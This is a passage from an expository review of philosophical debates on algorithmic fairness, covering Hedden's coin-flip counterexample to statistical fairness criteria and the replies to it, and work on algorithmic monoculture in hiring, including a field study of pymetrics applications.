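This can hold for two different values of b only if t is 0 and s is 1. Every actual positive then has a score of 1 and every actual negative has a score of 0, so the predictions are perfect.

Many researchers concluded that some unfairness is inevitable. Hedden quotes the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson: "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." On this view, we can only trade one kind of unfairness against another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) works out which combinations of violations are possible. Hedden suggests instead that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. If he is right, an algorithm can violate them without being unfair.

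### People, coins and rooms

Hedden tests the criteria by finding a perfectly fair algorithm and seeing which ones it violates. Any criterion it violates can't be necessary for fairness. No algorithm for predicting crime or job performance is uncontroversially fair, so he invents one that predicts coin flips.

Everyone is randomly assigned a coin and, separately, to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. The task is to predict who is a "heads person," meaning someone whose coin will land heads. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score, predicting heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

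Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the flips match the labels exactly. In room A, 9 of the 12 people and 1 of the 8 are therefore heads people. In room B, 6 of the people with coins labeled 0.6 and 4 of those with coins labeled 0.4 are heads people. Each room has 10 heads people and 10 tails people.

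| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to be heads people | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of actual heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Each row below the base rate shows a violation of one of the criteria. The other four violations concern the average score of tails people, the share of tails predictions that are right, the ratio of the two error rates, and the ratio of predicted to actual heads people. The base rates are equal here, although the impossibility theorems had made unequal base rates look like the source of the trouble.

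The algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. Ian Ayres had described a similar problem with tests for racial bias in policing, and Corbett-Davies and Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They think fairness requires treating borderline cases alike in every group, but error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far from the border, which has nothing to do with how the algorithm treats anyone.

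Calibration can't fail in this example, because a person with a score of 0.75 has a 0.75 chance of heads in either room. Bad luck could still make the actual results uneven, so Hedden states all eleven criteria in terms of expected results.

You might object that a prediction can't treat anyone unfairly if it leads to no action. Hedden replies that anyone who says this concedes that the algorithm is fair. He adds that a belief can arguably wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Many people think something was wrong with both her request and her belief that he was staff. We could also add prizes and penalties that depend on the predictions, and the algorithm would still not treat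 anyone differently because of their room.

### From coins to people

The argument extends beyond coins to any algorithm that predicts, say, loan defaults, provided that everyone it gives a score of x really has a probability x of defaulting. If the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms, the algorithm may violate all ten criteria, depending on who ends up where. The borrowers may have suffered injustice that affected their finances, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone *because of their room*.

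Random assignment would rarely produce rooms as different as Hedden's if each held thousands of people. This doesn't affect his logic, since one possible counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary, but it limits what we can learn from the example about actual cases. Hedden says that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, and he leaves open which criteria a fair algorithm could violate if they did. He also stresses that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and influences what people do and the information that algorithms use.

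Hedden accepts that a violation of a statistical criterion can be evidence of unfairness. Unequal false positive rates, for example, might be a sign that an algorithm is relying on race or on a proxy for race, such as zip code. The strength of this evidence depends on the groups' base rates and on how many clear and borderline cases each group contains.

He also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. If a fair algorithm contributes to unjust results, the best remedy may be to change something other than the algorithm. A court could use different risk thresholds for different groups, or a government could pay reparations or reform the tax code. Hedden compares this to congestion pricing, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, instead of abandoning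 the charge or adding complicated exemptions.

Such remedies aren't always available. Reparations may be politically impossible, and a company that sells an algorithm usually can't control how courts use it. Hedden thinks that in some of these cases there is good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it. But he doubts that the aim should be to satisfy one simple statistical criterion, since the effects of a false positive depend on what happens to the person afterwards. Others have divided the problem similarly. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Beigang argues that the search for one formal criterion of fair decision-making is misguided, because most machine learning systems make a prediction before they make a decision. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice and holds that procedural fairness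 rests on a single formal criterion.

### Defenses of equal error rates

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply most directly, in *People are not coins* (2022). They accept that the algorithm in the coin case is fair, but they think this is because each person's score depends only on that person's own coin. You can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but COMPAS has to rely on data about other people because a defendant can't be released over and over. They argue that the coin case therefore doesn't show what fairness requires of COMPAS, just as finding that one kind of whale can be healthy without being blue doesn't show that another kind can.

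Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally. A car insurer could set your premium using either your own driving record or the records of other people your age. The second method seems to hold you responsible for what others have done, and many philosophers think we have at least some duty to treat people as individuals. Viganò and colleagues don't conclude that such predictions are always wrong, since the predictions may prevent serious harm. But a prediction that needs this justification might be fair only if the harm from its mistakes is proportionate across groups, which equalized odds could ensure. They don't claim to know which criterion is right. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) says that they contest the argument's relevance to practitioners, not its correctness.

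Their objection works better against Hedden's coin example than against his second case. If courts sorted defendants into rooms by lot, the defendants' risk scores would still come from other people's records. False positive rates might differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how this would be unfair to anyone because of their room. Viganò and colleagues could answer that only socially important groups, such as races, need equal error rates. Hedden's examples don't refute that narrower requirement, but its defenders would have to explain why a history of oppression makes the predictions unfair, rather than the decisions or the society around them.

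Another way to defend equalized odds is to change what counts as a mistake. Suppose a person counts as an actual positive if their coin favors heads, however it lands. The algorithm then classifies all 40 people correctly, so both error rates are zero in each room and the counterexample disappears. But this version is much harder to check, because we can count rearrests but can't observe how likely each defendant was to reoffend. Hedden notes that part of the appeal of statistical criteria is that checking them requires only the predictions and the outcomes.

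### Doubts about calibration

Hedden gives a short positive argument for calibration. If the same score meant different probabilities for different groups, you would need to know a person's group to know what their score was evidence for. This seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He suggests in a footnote that fairness may require only that people with the same score be equally likely to have the predicted outcome whatever their group, even if that likelihood doesn't equal the score.

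Hedden doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, which may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership. These two requirements can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but you know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. You can then give calibrated scores only by using which room people are in. Hedden says he would be inclined to keep calibration and give up the ban on using group membership. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves more generally that no finite checklist of criteria is enough to guarantee fairness, because two groups can match on every item and still differ in some other way.

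According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Benjamin Eva argued in 2022 that the weaker version of calibration isn't sufficient for fairness and that another criterion, base rate tracking, is necessary. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. Suppose that in both groups 40% of people with a score of 0.1 reoffend, and 50% of people with a score of 0.9 do. This satisfies the weaker version of calibration. Now suppose that 90% of one group score 0.1 and the rest 0.9, while in the other group the proportions are reversed. The base rates are 41% and 49%, but the average scores are 0.18 and 0.82, so the algorithm greatly exaggerates the difference between the groups and violates base rate tracking.

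Full calibration within groups rules this out, because it makes each group's average score equal its base rate. The coin case satisfies base rate tracking for the same reason, so it gives us no grounds to reject Eva's criterion. Accepting the criterion wouldn't end the conflict between tests, though. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but is still incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, then found a different weakening of calibration, which they call Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds.

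A more basic objection is that calibration doesn't ensure that scores mean the same thing for different groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that this common interpretation is false, and connects the issue to the reference class problem, which is that everyone belongs to many groups and the probability we give them depends on which one we consider. Suppose that, in each of two racial groups, equal numbers of young and old people have a score of 0.5. In one group, 80% of the young people with that score reoffend and 20% of the old people do. In the other, these rates are reversed. Half of the people with that score reoffend in each group, so the score is calibrated by race. But a judge who knows that a defendant is young should draw opposite conclusions from the same score depending on the defendant's race. This can't happen in the coin case, because once you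 have read the label, nothing else about the person matters.

It is also unclear whether we apply calibration consistently. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* describes three claims that can't all be true: that a lack of calibration isn't unfair in job markets, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that the two don't differ in this respect. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) would reject the third, since it argues that violating calibration between groups is unfair in some contexts but not others.

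Hedden was still presenting his argument in March 2024, when UNC's *PPE Speaker Series* (2024) announced a talk whose abstract closely follows the paper's. He doesn't appear to have answered these critics in print.

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher goes further than Hedden by arguing that no statistical criterion, including calibration, is necessary or sufficient for fairness. He thinks that satisfying or violating a criterion can only be evidence of fairness or unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what we know about the algorithm and its task. On this view, the error rates ProPublica reported could be a good reason to investigate COMPAS without showing that it was biased. Good calibration might be only weak evidence that COMPAS was fair, since machine learning often produces calibrated scores even when nobody has tried to make them fair.

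## The 2026 study of many firms using one hiring algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, ask what happens when a whole industry relies on the same algorithm, whereas Hedden's 2021 paper is about whether a single algorithm treats different groups fairly. They call this industry-wide reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop, and contrast it with algorithmic polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think, although some of the objections have force. The paper came out online in April 2026 and later appeared in *Philosophical Perspectives*.

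### The fear of universal rejection

The writer Cathy O'Neil describes how one employer after another rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem in itself. They think such cases are worse than an ordinary bad decision because when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, they can arbitrarily shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck, and cites Creel and Hellman's view that this exclusion is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. Creel pointed out in the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society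 Seminar* (2025) that human mistakes, by contrast, tend to vary from one person to the next.

Algorithms don't have to be identical to produce similar outcomes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data made outcomes more alike. The results were less clear for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

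In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss at length, Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the whole system under one condition. There must be a workable alternative that imposes little burden and reduces such exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

### Exclusion when the number of jobs is fixed

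Hedden and Raghavan reply that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, even if they share an algorithm. Suppose firms hire one after another, each taking the top-ranked person still available. The runner-up at the first firm is then at the top of the list for the next. And if there is a fixed number of jobs and firms fill them all, the same number of people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

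Take three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each, and assume that every ranking is equally likely. Under monoculture there are six possible rankings, and C is left jobless in the two that put C last. Under polyculture there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. If Firm 1 hires first, C goes without in two situations:

- Firm 1 ranks A top (2 rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (3 rankings), which makes 6 pairs.
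- Firm 1 ranks B top (2 rankings) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (3 rankings), which makes another 6.

C's risk is therefore 2/6 under monoculture and 12/36 under polyculture, or one third each time.

Different algorithms give you several chances to get a high score, but they give every other applicant several chances too. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, prove that firms with a fixed number of jobs must therefore set a higher bar under polyculture. Suppose two firms can hire half of all applicants between them. If they share a score, they can take everyone above the median. If their scores are unrelated, they have to raise the bar to about the 71st percentile so that half of the applicants fall short at both firms (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

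Monoculture does change which applicants end up without a job. Peng and Garg find that some strong applicants are at greater risk, since one bad score counts against them at every firm. But everyone hired in their model of monoculture gets their first choice, because anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all of them.

Critics also worry that monoculture could exclude a whole social group. Suppose 100 candidates, in ten groups of ten, apply for 90 jobs at 90 firms. Under monoculture, a group is shut out if the one algorithm ranks its members in the bottom ten. Under polyculture, all 90 algorithms are far less likely to do this, but a group can be shut out even if they don't. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate can miss out even if every algorithm ranks them second, because each firm may have a different favorite.

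Which system is riskier for groups then depends on what we assume about the algorithms. If we know nothing about them and treat every ranking as equally likely, the risks are equal. If we know that every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If we know that no algorithm is that biased, monoculture is certain not to exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic. However, a group can suffer serious discrimination without losing every job, and these models don't show which system would reduce a group's share of the jobs more.

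### Chances and repeated rejection

One argument against monoculture is that people's chances before the outcome is known may matter. It holds that under monoculture your chance of a job is 0 or 1, depending on where the algorithm ranks you, while under polyculture most people have a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that a set of fixed algorithms used in a fixed order involves no randomness.

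They also question whether fairness requires spreading chances among candidates. The philosopher John Broome holds that people's chances of getting something should be proportional to their claims to it. Job candidates differ in merit, so perhaps the job should go to the best one. Even if Broome is right, monoculture might come closer to his ideal. Suppose two candidates ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving them 1 and 0 is off by 0.1 for each person, while giving them 0.5 and 0.5 is off by 0.4. This example assumes that the algorithm ranks the stronger candidate first. If it ranks the weaker one first, the chances are 0 and 1, which is off by 0.9 for each person.

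The exclusion objection is perhaps most worrying over time, since monoculture might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to recent work and new qualifications, and that polyculture can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its favorite and B gets nothing. If both rankings are reversed the next year, B gets nothing again. Under monoculture, reversing the shared ranking would give the first job to the candidate who had been ranked last.

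### Agency and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan say that applicants under monoculture can still gain from learning from a rejection and trying harder, unless the algorithm ignores things they can change, such as their education. This holds even if one central score follows them from firm to firm. They add that some of the extra control people have under polyculture is unfair. In Peng and Garg's model, sending more applications improves an applicant's prospects under polyculture but not under monoculture, and wealthier people can often afford to send more.

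The opposite worry is that a single algorithm is easier to game, so people can raise their score without becoming better candidates. An earlier model by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg supports this. Gaming one test helps only on that test, while real improvement helps a little on all tests, so gaming is most worthwhile when there is only one test. But under polyculture, an applicant could still pick one firm and game its algorithm. Averaging many algorithms into a single score would make gaming less worthwhile, and the result would be a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that agency doesn't clearly favor either system.

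### Pooling information

They take the informational objections more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, had shown that firms can make worse decisions overall by converging on one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would use alone. In their model, two firms each hire one person. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that moves second has no new information about the remaining candidates, whereas it would have an independent assessment if each firm made its own. Each firm may still do better by choosing the shared algorithm whatever the other does, so rational choices can leave both worse off.

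Peng and Garg find a much larger effect with many firms. In their model, each firm's estimate of a candidate is the candidate's true value plus a random error, and a candidate gets a job under polyculture if their highest score meets the hiring threshold. With enough firms, almost everyone's highest score includes a lucky error of about the same size, so the remaining differences reflect true value. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1. This result holds only if very large errors are rare, as they are in a bell curve. If large errors are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect luck, and in the limit polyculture is no better than hiring at random.

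Peng and Garg also tested this with models that predict income from census data. With Texas data, markets where five firms used different models were more accurate than all five corresponding monocultures in 47 of 50 comparisons. With California data, this happened in only 19 of 50.

Hedden and Raghavan have three replies. First, the models assume that errors under polyculture are independent, but real algorithms often learn from overlapping data, and human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive people. Hedden's argument about juries had the same problem with assuming that jurors are independent. Second, firms can look for good candidates whom a shared algorithm has overlooked. Third, drawing on work by Robert Kleinberg and co-authors, Hedden and Raghavan say that when firms choose freely, the best achievable result is at most twice as good as the one they reach. They call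 this possible harm modest, although it could mean losing half of the achievable value, and add that the loss is usually much smaller.

Their most important reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many others. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, in which each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble used the average of all the firms' estimates. With 25 firms, averaging would cut that standard deviation to 0.5/√25 = 0.1. The ensemble hired the best candidates on average, polyculture was a close second, and an ordinary monoculture did somewhat worse. The ensemble beats polyculture because every hiring decision uses all the firms' estimates, whereas under polyculture each firm uses only its own.

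This shows that a monoculture doesn't have to waste information, though a real one still might. To avoid that, somebody would have to collect all the data that the separate firms now collect, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical. To include every hiring manager's judgment, for example, you would have to ask them all, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

### Trying unfamiliar candidates

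Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection may be that if everyone relies on the same information, good options that look unpromising might go untried. The literature has barely developed this objection.

Suppose there are two options, each with an unknown probability of success, and everyone picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, people may stop trying it, and its record can never recover. Under monoculture, everyone sees one shared record, while under polyculture, *k* separate groups start with the same few results but afterwards each sees only its own new results.

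Let *p* be the probability, given those first results, that a group settles permanently on the worse option. In the long run, a monoculture fails to identify the better option with probability *p*. Under polyculture, an observer who pools all the records fails only if all *k* groups settle on the worse option, which has probability *pᵏ*. If at least one group settles on each option, both get tried indefinitely and the observer can tell which is better. With *p* = 0.2 and three groups, the probability of failure falls from 20% to 0.8%.

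This theorem is about what society could learn by pooling all the records. Each group is still as likely as the monoculture to settle on the worse option, so unless somebody pools the records, people's long-run choices are no better on average.

Hedden and Raghavan also note that platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately experiment, and that people with unusual tastes add some exploration of their own. In hiring, two firms can't employ the same person at once, so most firms have to try someone further down the list. They simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture, both in the quality of the people hired and in how well an observer could identify the best candidates afterwards. An ensemble hired better people than either and was about as good as polyculture for identifying the best. To keep the simulation manageable,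 they assumed that every firm learns how well the other firms' employees perform, which is rarely true.

### Four million real applications

In May 2026, a month after Hedden and Raghavan's paper appeared, Creel and four co-authors published the first large study of the exclusion worry in real hiring, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al. 2026). The study uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and then recommends or doesn't recommend them for each position. This monoculture is looser than Hedden and Raghavan's, because pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions and only 42 of those models served more than one employer. But 12 of the games were the same for everyone, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days.

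Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both figures are higher than we would expect if each position's decisions were independent. On average, pymetrics didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, so independent decisions would leave roughly 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions without a recommendation. The figure for ten positions is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation, while almost 36,000 people applied to exactly four.

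Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 people through 495 models. Every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to positions related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The study also found racial disparities. Under a common American standard, a position has adverse impact on a group if its members are selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Among applications from Black people, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and the equivalent figure for Asian people was 14.74%. The vendor's published analysis did not show these disparities because it combined all the positions, so disparities in different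 jobs cancelled out.

These disparities are evidence against the vendor's models, but they don't show that polyculture would be fairer. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture could make discrimination easier to detect. In this study, one vendor's records allowed researchers to examine 156 employers at once, but only because the vendor, pymetrics, agreed to share them.

It is also unclear how much of the repeated rejection was due to the shared vendor. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large companies. The rate of universal rejection in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race and age. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers with separate methods would still tend to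 reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality, and they acknowledge this as a limitation of the finding. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with three of them, Bana says that the paper contains no causal evidence.

### Getting considered and getting a job

The field study measures who gets past the first screen, while Hedden and Raghavan ask who ends up with a job. They argue that getting past the screen is often of little use if you aren't hired, though they grant that it may bring encouragement or interview practice, and that being considered by a human might be valuable in itself. They reject Creel's claim that people who are screened out never had a chance, comparing them to a team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began.

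Their reason holds up well if we are counting people. Suppose 100 people apply to two firms with ten jobs each, and each firm screens out 40 of them. If the firms share an algorithm, both screen out the same 40 people, leaving 60 to compete for the 20 jobs. If their decisions are unrelated, both screen out only about 16 of the same people, leaving 84 to compete. Polyculture gets 24 more people past at least one screen, but 80 people go without a job either way.

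Hedden and Raghavan's argument is weaker on how long the same people stay unemployed. They expect a decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent work, but pymetrics scored people on games and could reuse the results for most of a year. It also isn't clear that fully automated hiring is the worst case for exclusion, as they suggest when they choose to study it. In their model, firms move down the list as the top candidates take jobs, whereas the standard pymetrics cutoff stayed at 0.5 however many stronger applicants had already found work. Still, the field study has no data on final hiring decisions, and 84% of its applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, so it can't show that anyone stayed unemployed because of pymetrics.

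Hedden and Raghavan thank Creel for feedback, the field study's acknowledgements include Raghavan, and Creel and Raghavan co-authored a 2025 paper on how shared pricing algorithms can reduce competition. But neither of the 2026 papers cites the other, and Creel doesn't appear to have answered Hedden and Raghavan in print. In *The effects of an “algorithmic monoculture” depend on the details*, a September MIT News article on Hedden and Raghavan's paper, Zewe (2026) reports Hedden's view that whether monoculture is bad depends on the domain and the algorithm's accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan would like to see studies of industries as they move towards or away from a shared algorithm, which could separate the effect of sharing from differences between applicants.
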